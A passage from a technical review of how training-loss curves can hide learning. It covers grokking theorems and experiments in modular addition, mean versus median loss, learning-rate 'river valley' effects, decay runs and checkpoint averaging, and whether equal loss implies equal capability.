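(cos wa + cos wb)² = 1 + ½ cos 2wa + ½ cos 2wb + cos w(a + b) + cos w(a − b).

Only the term in a + b is useful for addition. The mean squares of the four waves are 1/8, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/2, so the Fourier fraction is 0.5/1.25, or 0.4. The network that separates the classes by the widest margin (in one particular norm) has the same fraction when all its neurons square their inputs.

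The fraction can also rise because activity unrelated to the sum fades, even if the useful part does not grow. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan therefore also refit a readout on the training pairs alone and test it on held-out pairs.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Both theorems cover networks with one hidden layer that train on cross-entropy from specially constructed starting weights.

The half-grid theorem applies to every prime p of at least 101. The training set contains the pairs whose difference b − a is a nonzero square modulo p, which is just under half of all pairs. Throughout a fixed stretch of training, the network answers every training pair correctly, and its loss varies by less than 0.45 percent and stays within 0.0201 nats of log p, the loss of a uniform guess. Over the same stretch, held-out accuracy rises from zero to 100 percent and the Fourier fraction rises by more than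 0.0998.

The proof starts with three groups of neurons. A core group already gives the correct sum a small advantage. A group of helper neurons has no effect on the output and no component that depends only on the sum. A group of harmful neurons responds only to held-out pairs, where it pushes the network towards wrong answers. Weight decay shrinks the helper neurons, which raises the Fourier fraction. It also shrinks the harmful neurons, which allows the core group to determine the held-out answers. The theorem describes something like the cleanup phase, in which interference disappears, and not the discovery of a method for adding.

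The random-split theorem requires neither the special training set nor the near-uniform loss. Each pair enters the training set with probability 80 percent, and the loss stays within 5 percent of a chosen positive level, which can be arbitrarily small. The network answers every training pair correctly, but its held-out accuracy stays near zero until a step fixed in advance, when it jumps to nearly 100 percent. The refitted readout is already accurate after the first update. Because the starting features can already express every function of the two inputs, the refit improves by selecting a better combination of them, not because the network has gained a new feature. The Fourier fraction rises at every update but remains on the order of 1/p.

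These theorems show what is possible, but neither shows that a network with ordinary random weights would ever reach the constructed starting states. At p = 101, the half-grid theorem requires at least 515,302 hidden neurons. The width formula in the random-split theorem would give about 102 million neurons at p = 101, but that theorem holds only above some unspecified prime.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also tried the half-grid split at p = 101 with random starting weights and only 512 neurons. In the ten runs with the smaller of two output-layer step sizes, the loss varied by at most 1 percent from update 1,000 to 40,000. By the end of the runs at both step sizes, the refitted readout classified every held-out pair correctly, while the networks' own accuracy on those pairs was only 25 to 47 percent. But the networks still got between 2 and 14 training pairs wrong. Because they had not finished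 fitting their data, the experiment resembles the early plateaus of the previous section more than grokking.

### Twenty runs on a window fixed in advance

The main experiment is closer to normal practice, with ordinary random weights, a random split and 512 hidden neurons. The task is addition modulo 31, with 768 pairs for training and 193 held out. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used development runs to choose the training settings and the window, updates 4,500 to 12,000, and fixed both before drawing the starting weights and splits for 20 new runs.

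In all 20 runs, the model answered every training pair correctly at every update in the window, and the training loss varied by 6.33 to 7.81 percent. The lowest loss in each run was between 1.456 and 1.498 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 23 percent for the correct answer. Held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 91.7 and 98.4 percent, and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to nearly 0.12.

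The network's features could support accurate predictions well before the network itself predicted accurately. At update 6,000, the refitted readout was over 70 percent accurate on held-out pairs in every run, while no network had exceeded 5.7 percent. The refitted readout reached 90 percent by update 6,500, and the networks reached that level between updates 9,631 and 11,665, about 3,100 to 5,200 updates later. The lead is approximate because the researchers tested the refitted readout only every 500 updates.

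The Fourier fraction rose mostly because other variation in the hidden activations shrank. Total variation fell to about a fifth of its initial value, while the part that depends on the sum grew by 22 to 31 percent. The training logits also shrank by about a third. That alone would have raised the loss, but the loss stayed stable, which implies that a larger share of what remained in the logits favored the correct answer. Much of the late learning consists of removing what does not generalize, as in Nanda and colleagues' network.

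Because the researchers fixed the window in advance, they could not pick a convenient stretch of the new runs, but the settings were not typical. They found no suitable configuration in an initial search of 96 runs at p = 17, then chose this one from a second search of 48 runs, using a rule that took held-out accuracy into account. The 20 runs therefore show that the effect is repeatable under these settings, but they do not establish that it is common.

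The complete loss curve also looks less like stalled training than the window alone does. The loss fell to about 0.8 nats near update 1,850, then climbed to about 1.5 by update 4,500, where the window begins. Inside the window, it rose to a peak of about 1.6 and then declined slightly. A developer would have noticed the climb and might have investigated it.

After the peak, the training loss decreased by 1.5 to 3.4 percent while the networks' held-out accuracy rose from 10 to 90 percent. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan tested whether the recovery depends on this decrease, using 20 new runs at p = 23. To pass, a run's loss had to stay within 0.5 percent of its running maximum until held-out accuracy reached 90 percent, and end no lower than it started. Only 10 runs passed, fewer than the 18 their preregistered rule required. A second preregistered test, on another 20 runs, followed the recovery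 only up to 50 percent accuracy. All 20 passed, and the loss was 3.8 to 5.9 percent higher at the end than at the start. Roughly half of the recovery can therefore occur without a falling training loss.

### Where the effect breaks down

For other networks, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's criterion requires a band around the late peak of the loss in which the loss, averaged over consecutive pairs of updates, stays within about 3 percent of the peak. At least three quarters of the rise in held-out accuracy from 10 to 90 percent must occur in this band. The network must also answer every training pair correctly at each check in the band, raise its Fourier fraction by at least 0.02, and finish with at least 99 percent held-out accuracy.

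| Network | Prime | Runs that met the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 23 | 9 of 10 |
| One hidden layer | 31 | 4 of 10 |
| One hidden layer | 47, 61 and 101 | 0 of 10 at each |
| Two hidden layers | 31 | 34 of 40 |
| Three hidden layers | 31 | 40 of 40 |
| Four hidden layers | 31 | 39 of 40 |
| Five hidden layers | 31 | 38 of 40 |
| Four hidden layers | 23 | 0 of 20 |
| Four hidden layers, twice as wide | 31 | 0 of 4 |
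| Three hidden layers, normalized gradients instead of polar steps | 31 | 0 of 20 |

At primes of 47 or more, the networks with one hidden layer still got some training pairs wrong during the window, so they had not fully fitted their data. The deeper networks did well at p = 31, for which the researchers had tuned them, but the same settings failed at a smaller prime and at a greater width. After retuning, held-out accuracy rose without a substantial fall in the loss in 155 of 160 deeper networks at p = 47 and 61, but only 9 met the full criterion. When these networks trained on only half of the pairs, the training loss also failed to reflect the learning, but it typically more than doubled during the recovery instead of staying on a plateau.

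The result for normalized-gradient updates, which follow the gradient but are scaled to a fixed length, is the most relevant to ordinary training. Networks trained this way still generalized, but their loss kept falling while they did. The flat curve therefore depended on the polar updates. However, the researchers reused settings calibrated for polar steps, and tuning them separately for normalized gradients might produce a plateau.

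Transformers needed a further modification. With one block and p = 113, the training loss fell by 7 to 10 percent while held-out performance recovered in all ten runs. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan then multiplied the logits by a trained factor that decays slowly from 2 towards 1. With this factor, the loss rose by a median of 33 percent during the recovery, while every training pair stayed correct at each check. When they held the factor constant, the loss fell again. The decaying factor had in effect made the network steadily less confident. This shows how easily confidence can mask an improvement, but also that the design caused the loss to rise. Transformers with two blocks behaved similarly at first, but began to make training errors after they had generalized, and none passed.

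The refitted readout also lost its lead in the transformers. In the ten runs at p = 113, it reached 50 percent held-out accuracy a median of 1,200 updates after the network did. The fitting procedure gives equal weight to all 56 possible frequencies, but the features carried only 7 to 13 of them. When the researchers limited the refit to the 8 frequencies strongest on the training data, it led the network by a median of 700 updates. The network's own logits, filtered to the same 8 frequencies, led the unfiltered network by about as much, so the gain came from removing memorized terms and not from a better readout. This filter resembles the restricted loss but can be applied without the finished network, provided one knows that the task has a solution in terms of frequencies.

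### Would an ordinary held-out curve have shown it?

In the 20 main runs, this learning was largely visible to a developer who plotted held-out accuracy. Held-out accuracy rose from zero to over 90 percent within the window, so nobody who saw that curve would have thought that learning had stopped. Computing the refit's accuracy also requires held-out pairs with known answers, so anyone who can use the refit can test the network directly.

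The refit gives earlier warning than held-out accuracy. Between updates 4,500 and 6,000, a fifth of the window, held-out accuracy stayed below 6 percent while the features became good enough for a new output layer to answer most held-out pairs correctly. The lead over held-out loss might be smaller, because that loss can improve before any answer changes. In the transformers, the unfiltered refit gave no early warning.

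Nanda and colleagues' network is a better counterexample to the objection, because its held-out loss also stayed flat during the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation. The restricted loss fell during that time, but they could compute it only after analyzing the finished network, so in practice the early stage would have been hidden from a developer in the middle of such a run. In Power and colleagues' division task, the held-out loss was misleading because it rose during most of the delay.

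The objection also holds only if the held-out data test the ability in question. This is easy to arrange for a single task but harder for a language model, because its held-out loss averages over many tasks.

### Claims of grokking in language-model pretraining

Whether language models grok during pretraining is a separate question from whether they can learn while a loss is flat. Small networks grok under fairly narrow conditions. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that the range of model sizes that consistently grok becomes narrower as the prime p grows. At p = 193, 197 and 199, no size tested showed a delay in every one of the ten random seeds. *Omnigrok* (2022) attributes grokking to weights that start too large and shrink slowly. It reports grokking for images, film reviews and molecules, but only in a weaker form and with a somewhat unusual training setup. Pretraining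 also leaves little room for the early memorization from which grokking starts when the model sees most of the text only once.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) claim to have found "local grokking" in OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion parameters that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The researchers compared ten checkpoints. They counted a training sample as memorized once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. They then grouped training samples by when they were memorized, grouped benchmark questions by when the model began answering them consistently correctly, and matched the groups by the similarity of their text. In the four mathematics pairs they present, benchmark accuracy rises well after the training loss has leveled off. They found no such delay across the model's training data and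 benchmarks as a whole.

The grouping makes this pattern nearly inevitable. If researchers select training samples whose loss is stable after step p, their average loss will be flat after step p, and if they select questions that the model answers correctly from step q, accuracy on those questions will jump at step q. If q is later than p, the pair will look like grokking, even if learning the samples had nothing to do with answering the questions. A low loss is also weak evidence of memorization in a run with almost no repetition, since the text may be predictable. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a sample can settle before the model has trained on it.

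They also propose signals that a developer could compute from the training data alone. After the loss on a group of samples leveled off, the model sent different samples through increasingly similar sequences of experts, and the choice of experts changed more smoothly from layer to layer. Both trends correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy (0.92 to 0.99 in absolute value), while validation loss showed no consistent relationship with it. But the analysis leaves out checkpoints from before accuracy began to rise, so it covers fewer than ten. For mathematics it may include as few as four, because the rank correlations there are 0.9487 in absolute value, which is what four checkpoints in perfect order except for one tie would give. Any two quantities that change steadily during training would correlate strongly over so few checkpoints.

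*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the OLMoE study on two other grounds. Li and colleagues fine-tuned every checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it, so the changes in accuracy may not come from pretraining alone. They also defined grokking by the training loss, without comparing seen and unseen examples.

Muckatira and colleagues trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps. They tested the models on sentence pairs such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. A pair counts as exposed if its critical phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", occurs word for word in the training text.

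On five grammatical patterns, the 60-million-parameter model reached 80 percent accuracy 100 to 900 steps earlier on exposed pairs than on unexposed pairs. To check that the lag didn't come from the sizes of the two groups, the researchers divided the same pairs at random 1,000 times. For each of the five patterns, the observed lag was significantly longer than the lags from the random divisions in at least two training runs. The researchers selected these patterns from 67, mostly by excluding those the model learned too early or never learned well. A sixth eligible pattern showed no lag.

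These lags last hundreds of steps in a short run, whereas the delay in the division task was thousandfold. Because the training loss fell smoothly throughout, the lags are evidence that an average conceals when particular abilities generalize, but not that learning continues on a plateau. They may also be due to word frequency rather than exposure to the phrases. A phrase is more likely to occur in web text if its words are common, and Wang and colleagues found that language models learn common tokens earlier than rare ones. The random divisions don't rule this out, because they mix common and rare phrases in both groups. Deleting a random half of the phrases from the training text and training again would separate the effect of having seen a phrase from that of its words being common.

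## How confidence and the learning rate distort the loss curve

Overconfidence can raise a language model's mean loss even while most of its predictions improve. It is probably also why the held-out loss rose in Power and colleagues' division task. Separately, a high learning rate, which makes each update larger, can keep the loss high. Both effects can occur without a hidden circuit, and developers can check for them without looking inside the network.

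### One confident miss against nine gains

Take ten held-out tokens. Training raises the probability of the correct token from 0.5 to 0.9 on nine of them and lowers it from 0.1 to 0.0001 on the tenth. The mean loss is

before: (9 × 0.693 + 2.303) / 10 = 0.854 nats,

after: (9 × 0.105 + 9.210) / 10 = 1.016 nats.

The mean loss rises by 19 percent, while the median of the ten losses falls from 0.693 to 0.105. If the model already ranked a wrong token first in the tenth case, its accuracy has not fallen.

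The gains count for less because the loss on a token at probability 0.5 can fall by only 0.693 nats, but it can rise without limit. *Planning to Learn*, a 2026 paper, interprets the loss as error added up over future learning. If the log-odds of the correct token, ln(p/(1 − p)), rose steadily from their present value, the cross-entropy loss would equal the total error, 1 − p, over all of that future learning. A token at probability 0.0001 has log-odds of −9.2, so its log-odds would have to rise by about 9.2, mostly with an error close to 1, to reach a probability of 0.5.

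The higher mean loss is still a correct measure of likelihood. Multiplying the ten probabilities shows that the later model gives the whole set of correct tokens about a fifth of the probability the earlier one did. The mean is misleading only if a developer reads it as a measure of how many predictions improved.

Part of a rise in loss may come from poor calibration. A model is calibrated if the tokens it gives a probability of 80 percent are correct 80 percent of the time. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and is right 80 percent of the time. If it always gives its choice a probability of 0.8, its average loss is 0.50 nats. If it always gives 0.99 instead, its average loss is 0.93 nats, even though its answers are the same.

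To test for overconfidence, a developer can divide all the logits by one constant, fitted on separate held-out data, and compute the loss again. This doesn't change the ranking of the tokens. In the two-answer example, a constant of about 3.3 brings the loss back to 0.50. If the ten tokens above were also choices between two options, the best rescaling would give a mean loss of 0.693 nats before training and 0.646 after, so the later model would have the lower loss. Any rise that remains after rescaling has a cause other than general overconfidence.

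### Mean and median loss in two experiments

Guo, Dennis and colleagues (*When Mean CE Fails*, 2026) compared mean and median loss in two settings. In the first, they taught 120 invented facts to Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They wrote each fact as 30 question-answer pairs, 20 for training and 10 held out, and trained a small set of added weights for 12 epochs. They computed the loss on the expected answer and counted a reply as correct if it contained that answer.

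From epoch 4 to epoch 12, the mean held-out loss rose by 60 percent, from 0.216 to 0.346 nats, while accuracy fell only from 87.7 to 84.8 percent. The median loss fell from 0.00094 to 0.0001 nats, but the 95th percentile, which only 5 percent of tokens exceed, rose from 1.01 to 1.49. Most of the 20 test questions with the highest losses were fill-in-the-blank questions where the model gave a question mark a higher probability than the missing name. The model could still answer questions about the same facts in other wordings, so it had not lost the facts, but it did fail on this format.

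Across the 12 epochs, the median had a correlation of 0.84 with the failure rate, compared with 0.27 for the mean. Much of the median's correlation probably comes from the first few epochs, when both it and the failure rate fell. Later the median kept falling while failures became slightly more common, so a developer who picked the checkpoint with the lowest median would have chosen epoch 12. Selecting by the mean or the 95th percentile would have led to epoch 4, which had the best accuracy in the study's comparison of selection rules, although the mean exaggerated the later deterioration.

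The second experiment used distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities of a "teacher". Guo and colleagues trained a teacher with about 34 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and then trained students of the same size. For some students, they kept only the teacher's K most probable tokens at each position and rescaled those probabilities to sum to one. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated 200 story continuations from each model on a scale from 1 to 5.

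| Model | Mean loss (nats) | Median loss (nats) | 95th percentile (nats) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
| Student, all tokens | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 40 | 1.520 | 0.620 | 5.88 | 1.97 |
| Student, top 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
| Student, top 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

The student with the worst mean loss wrote the highest-rated stories. Its lead over the student trained on all tokens was statistically significant, but its lead over the teacher was not.

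A lower median here need not mean the student has learned more. Suppose the teacher gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and its top five tokens 0.8 in total. The student's target for the correct token is then 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Matching this target lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.47 nats without any new knowledge. The target is zero for every token outside the top five, so the loss rises sharply whenever one of them is correct. Sharper probabilities also make the model sample unlikely words less often when generating text. All the models used the same sampling settings, so the teacher might have received a similar rating with settings that favored likely words more.

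The mean loss tracked the rating well in ordinary training. Guo and colleagues also rated 18 checkpoints from runs without distillation, which differed in model size, learning rate and length of training. The mean loss had a correlation of −0.977 with the rating, about the same as the median. The two measures ranked 96 percent of checkpoint pairs in the same order, compared with 51 percent among the teacher and its students and 18 percent among the Qwen epochs. Guo and colleagues call this share concordance, and computing it takes almost no extra work once the token losses are available. Low concordance is a sign that the choice of measure matters, but it doesn't show developers which measure to trust.

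### Where the median misleads

The median can hide learning even more completely than the mean. Suppose that 5 percent of the held-out tokens are the answers to calculations, that the loss on each falls from 4 nats to 1, and that the median loss over all tokens is 0.6. The mean falls by 0.15 nats, but the median doesn't change because the losses on these tokens are still above it. The median would also stay at 0.6 if the loss on those answers rose from 4 nats to 10.

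This matters whenever the rare tokens are important, such as the figures in a financial report or the one name that answers a question. The TinyStories teacher already had a loss below 0.5 nats on 47 percent of tokens, so the median mostly reflects easy predictions. Guo and colleagues themselves recommend the mean for measuring likelihood and the calibration of rare tokens, and suggest reporting it alongside the median and the 95th percentile. For a known skill, the loss on the relevant tokens is a more direct measure than any of these three.

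### A high learning rate and the river valley

The learning rate affects the loss differently, by changing where the weights are at the time of measurement. Many developers now use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the rate rises during a short warmup, stays constant for most of the run and falls quickly at the end. The loss improves slowly during the long stable phase, then drops sharply when the rate starts to fall. The older cosine schedule instead lowers the rate gradually throughout the run, and *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the loss then improves more slowly near the end.

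Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain the drop by picturing the loss as a river valley. The loss rises steeply on both sides of the valley and falls gently along the river at the bottom. Each update uses a random batch of data, so the gradient is noisy, and large steps keep pushing the weights up the hillsides while also moving them quickly downstream. Lowering the learning rate lets the weights settle near the river, where the loss is lower.

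Two weights are enough to see the effect. Let the loss be a constant plus

½x² − 0.01y,

and let each gradient for x include random noise with a standard deviation of 2. With learning rate η, every step lowers the loss along y by 0.0001η, while the bouncing in x adds about η nats on average. Two runs that start on the river then compare as follows.

| Learning rate | Gain along the river after 10,000 steps (nats) | Loss added by bouncing (nats) | Net change in measured loss (nats) |
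|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.105 | +0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

The measured losses are almost equal, but the first run has made ten times as much progress. If its learning rate then falls steadily to zero over 1,000 steps, the loss drops by about 0.1 nats, of which only 0.005 nats comes from further movement along the river.

The bouncing in this example reaches its full size within a few dozen steps and then adds a constant amount to the loss. After that, the loss curve is too high, but its slope correctly reflects progress along the river. The curve falls by 0.1 nats over the 10,000 steps, which would look flat on a plot of a loss near 3 nats. A high learning rate therefore distorts comparisons between runs with different rates, or before and after a rate change, more than it distorts a long stretch at one rate. The bouncing could cancel a gain completely only while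 it was growing.

Wen and colleagues prove a more general version, defining the river as a curve along which the gradient points in the direction of least curvature. Progress along the river is proportional to the sum of the learning rates, and the extra loss is roughly proportional to the current rate. The proof for noisy gradients assumes that the river is straight and that there is no noise along it. Real training does not satisfy these assumptions. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) finds that momentum speeds up progress along the river mainly by allowing larger learning rates.

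Wen and colleagues suggest that language produces such a valley because predictable tokens form the gentle direction and ambiguous ones the steep hillsides. In their simplified model, which predicts a resident's name from a city, the total curvature for each city is 1 − Σp², where p is the probability of each name. It is 0.5 if two names are equally common and 0.02 if one name accounts for 99 percent of residents. A small error in the logits therefore raises the loss far more when the answer is uncertain.

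They also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on sentences about such cities. Lowering the learning rate reduced the loss more for cities with varied names, although the correlation was moderate (0.388). For cities where one name dominates, the loss was slightly lower with a constant learning rate. This suggests that much of the drop in loss at the end of a run may come from better calibration on ambiguous tokens, and that the model may learn predictable facts during the stable phase.

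### Later tests and a rival explanation

If large steps make the weights bounce between the two sides of a valley, the loss should be lower between two checkpoints than at either one. Wen and colleagues tested this on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by measuring the loss along the straight line between the weights at 20 and 25 billion tokens. With a constant learning rate, the loss dipped in the middle. When they lowered the rate from 20 billion tokens onwards, the loss fell steadily from the first checkpoint to the second.

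*Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (Belloni, Noci and Orvieto, 2026) reports both patterns in a 160-million-parameter language model and in a small image classifier. The effect is therefore not specific to language or to transformers, which is some evidence that ambiguous words are not its only source.

The dip is also weak evidence for a river, because two noisy points on opposite sides of an ordinary round bowl would have lower ground between them too. Belloni and colleagues discuss a rival explanation by Schaipp and colleagues, who reproduced the loss curve without any valley. They used a standard bound for convex functions, which are bowl-shaped in every direction. The loss of a real network is not convex, but along the training path it satisfied a weaker version of convexity in nearly all of the checks by Belloni and colleagues. Under both explanations, the loss should drop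 when the learning rate does. The explanations differ in the shape of the loss surface, which matters less to a developer reading the curve.

In *Through the River*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2025) ran a more discriminating test. They trained 124-million-parameter models at a constant learning rate, some with the common optimizer AdamW and others with Schedule-Free AdamW, which in effect averages the weights during training. From each checkpoint, they then trained briefly with AdamW while lowering the learning rate from 0.0001 to zero. The starting rate was a tenth or less of the rates in the main runs, so the weights could settle without moving far. The loss dropped sharply for the AdamW checkpoints and hardly at all for the well-tuned Schedule-Free ones. The drop returned when the Schedule-Free optimizer had poor momentum settings. The size of the drop therefore seems to depend on how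 much the weights were bouncing, as the river-valley account predicts.

The account also implies that reducing the noise by any method should help. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) derives that the noise depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size, and reports that using larger batches late in training works about as well as using a lower learning rate.

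Other plateaus at a high learning rate occur because the steps are too large for the curvature of the loss surface. Zhou and colleagues cut the warmup to 16 steps and saw the loss spike and then level off early in training, when the surface is very sharply curved. On a quadratic bowl with curvature λ, a step with a learning rate of 2/λ moves a weight to the same height on the opposite side, so the loss does not fall. A longer warmup fixes this kind of plateau.

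### Short decay runs

A developer can test whether a flat stretch of the loss curve hides progress by copying two checkpoints from it, one early and one late. The developer then trains each copy separately from the main run, lowering the learning rate to near zero, and compares the final held-out losses. If the later copy's loss is lower by more than the usual difference between repeated runs, the high learning rate was hiding progress made during that stretch.

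A single copy can't show this, because its loss will probably drop as the bouncing dies down even if the main run has made no progress for weeks.

Both copies need the same decay shape and AdamW settings. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), summarizing experiments by Dremov and colleagues, notes that both affect the result. The copies should also train on the same data mixture as the main run. Many developers switch to better data near the end of training. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the switch to a higher-quality mixture and the start of the decay both came after 80 percent of the 25 trillion training tokens, so a drop in loss at that point could come from either the data or the decay.

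The point at which the learning rate decay starts also affects the final loss. Wen and colleagues got similar final losses when the decay took 8 to 12 percent of the training steps, but starting it just after a spike in the loss raised the final loss by 0.01 nats or more. In one run the increase was 0.02 nats, which could hide a real gain between two checkpoints. They advise waiting until the loss recovers or going back to a checkpoint before the spike.

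Short training runs with a decaying learning rate reveal progress only when lowering the rate improves the model's predictions. If two checkpoints reach the same loss after such runs, one may still have learned features that it can't yet use to make predictions, such as the carry in an addition problem.

### Averaging recent weights

Averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints is a check that takes less compute, because it needs no further training. The random displacements partly cancel, so the average lies closer to the river than any one checkpoint. In the two-weight example, averaging four checkpoints 1,000 steps apart reduces the loss caused by bouncing from 0.105 to 0.026 nats. The average also lags behind the newest checkpoint by 1,500 steps, which adds 0.015 nats, so the total loss falls by about 0.064 nats.

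Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *WSM* that averaging checkpoints approximates lowering the learning rate. Each checkpoint is the previous one plus an update, so an equal average of four successive checkpoints contains the first checkpoint in full, three quarters of the next update, half of the one after and a quarter of the last. A linearly decaying learning rate would scale the updates in the same proportions. Other weightings of the checkpoints imitate other decay shapes. The match is only approximate because the smaller steps in a real decay run would lead to different model weights, and so to different gradients.

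Tian and colleagues compared the two methods on a language model with 16.3 billion parameters, starting both from the same checkpoint at 10.2 trillion tokens. One branch trained for another 400 billion tokens with a falling learning rate, and the other kept the rate constant and averaged its checkpoints. The best averaged model scored 1.3 points higher across a set of benchmarks than the best checkpoint from the falling-rate branch. The length of training the average covered mattered more than the number of checkpoints in it. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) found that averaging matched a falling rate in a similar comparison over 250 billion tokens.

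*Nemotron 3 Super* used checkpoint averages to track a 120-billion-parameter model during the stable phase of training. At each checkpoint, the developers tried averaging over windows of 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens and kept the best result. Its mean score on 12 benchmarks was 2 to 4 points higher than the latest checkpoint's, though choosing the window by the same scores inflates this gain somewhat. The developers estimate that averaging could replace decay runs totalling about 4 trillion tokens, or 16 percent of the training budget.

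The advantage of averaging almost vanished once the learning rate fell, as expected if averaging mainly removes the effects of bouncing. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) likewise reports little benefit from averaging checkpoints after the decay. In tests on a smaller Nemotron model, averages used in place of long decay runs of 1 to 1.5 trillion tokens did no better than the decay runs themselves. A wide window includes old weights, and if the low-loss path through the space of weights curves, the average of distant points can fall off that path and have a higher loss. To compare two stages of a run, a developer should therefore use the same window and spacing at both, and confirm a surprising result with a pair of short decay runs.

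## Whether models with equal loss have equal capabilities

Short decay runs and weight averaging make the losses of two checkpoints easier to compare, but developers usually want to know what a model can do, and two models can reach the same loss with different sizes and amounts of training data. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the held-out loss of small language models. According to this formula, a 600-million-parameter model trained on 5 billion tokens and a 190-million-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens both reach a loss of about 3.02. If equal loss meant equal capabilities, these two models would do equally well on any test, and a flat loss curve would mean capabilities had stopped improving.

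### One curve for models of different sizes

The definition of the loss does not guarantee that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, because few of the tokens in the average are relevant to a particular test question.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested how well average loss predicts performance in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, using the same text mixture, tokenizer and architecture for all three. About every 43 billion tokens, they evaluated a checkpoint by prompting it without further training. The 12 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, covered trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, ambiguous pronouns, exam questions and math word problems.

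When the researchers plotted task scores against training loss, the points for all three model sizes fell on the same curve. On eight of the tasks, the rank correlation between loss and score was between −0.947 and −0.996. It was weaker, at −0.80 and −0.83, on the exam collections MMLU and C-Eval, where the models did no better than guessing until the loss was fairly low. These correlations pool the three models, so they would be weaker if the curves were far apart. But they are strong partly because loss falls and scores rise during any successful training run.

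In a second experiment, Du and colleagues removed a possible distortion from unfinished learning-rate schedules. They trained 28 more models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens, and let each one complete its own schedule. The finished models again fell on common curves. Their intermediate checkpoints followed the same trend with more scatter, as one would expect if a high learning rate had raised some of the losses. The researchers also read losses and scores off the published plots for LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, and found a similar match, except that early in its training the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller ones at the same loss. They suspect that smoothing in the original plots caused this, but could not check.

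Later work suggests that the training data are the most important thing to hold constant. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that loss still corresponds to capability when the model size, training settings, architecture and even the tokenizer change, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. That study's title, *LLMs on the Line: Data Determines Loss-to-Loss Scaling Laws*, refers to laws that relate one loss to another, so the result may be firmer for the loss on downstream text than for accuracy. Lourie and colleagues assume the correspondence holds when they draw conclusions about capabilities from the losses of small models.

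Qin and colleagues studied what happens when a training run reuses its data. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens from one corpus. They then extended training by either repeating the text, for 64 passes in some runs, or adding paraphrases. Another language model wrote the paraphrases by turning the documents into questions, tables and similar formats. The researchers kept the architecture, batch size, sequence length and held-out documents the same, but tuned the learning rate and weight decay.

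Mean accuracy on five benchmarks followed a single curve against held-out loss for all model sizes and both ways of extending the data. The average loss on reference answers to math, trivia and programming problems did too. The researchers measured loss on these problems because models this small answer them almost at random. Paraphrasing changes the style of the text and may add knowledge from the model that wrote the paraphrases, so the relationship between loss and performance held under some changes to the data. But every paraphrase came from a document in the same corpus, and averaging over several benchmarks can hide differences on individual tasks that cancel out.

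These matches probably occur because the data largely determine the order in which models learn. Wang and colleagues found that the loss on the same tokens fell at similar steps in runs with different random seeds. If models of different sizes also learn in roughly the same order, but at different speeds, two models with equal average loss will have learned roughly the same things. Training on different data can change the order, and models with equal loss may then have different capabilities.

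### Equal averages from different data

Suppose that 1 percent of held-out tokens belong to mathematical text and that two models both have an average loss of 2 nats. The first trained on a lot of mathematics and has a loss of 1 nat on those tokens, while the second has a loss of 3 nats. These losses correspond to probabilities of 37 and 5 percent for the correct token. The averages are equal if the first model has a loss of 2.01 nats on all the other tokens and the second has a loss of 1.99, a difference of only 0.02 nats.

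Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models on the same sources of web text, code and mathematics, but in different proportions. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, but this comparison did not hold loss constant. The researchers also compared published models from several developers and found that models with the same average loss on benchmark text had different scores on MMLU and BBH. Those models differ in architecture and training methods as well as in data, so the two comparisons make data a plausible cause of the score differences but do not isolate its effect.

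Ge and colleagues then replaced the average loss with a weighted one:

C = −(1/N) Σ wᵢ log p(token i | preceding tokens),

where N is the number of characters in the text. If all the weights are equal, C is proportional to the ordinary loss per character. If only the mathematical tokens have positive weight, C clearly separates the two models in the example above. A small layer added to a frozen language model computes each weight from the text up to and including the token, and a sigmoid converts C into a predicted benchmark score:

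A = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + exp(−α(C − β))).

Here γ is the score expected from guessing, such as 0.25 with four options, and α and β set the steepness and position of the curve. α is negative when a lower weighted loss goes with a higher score.

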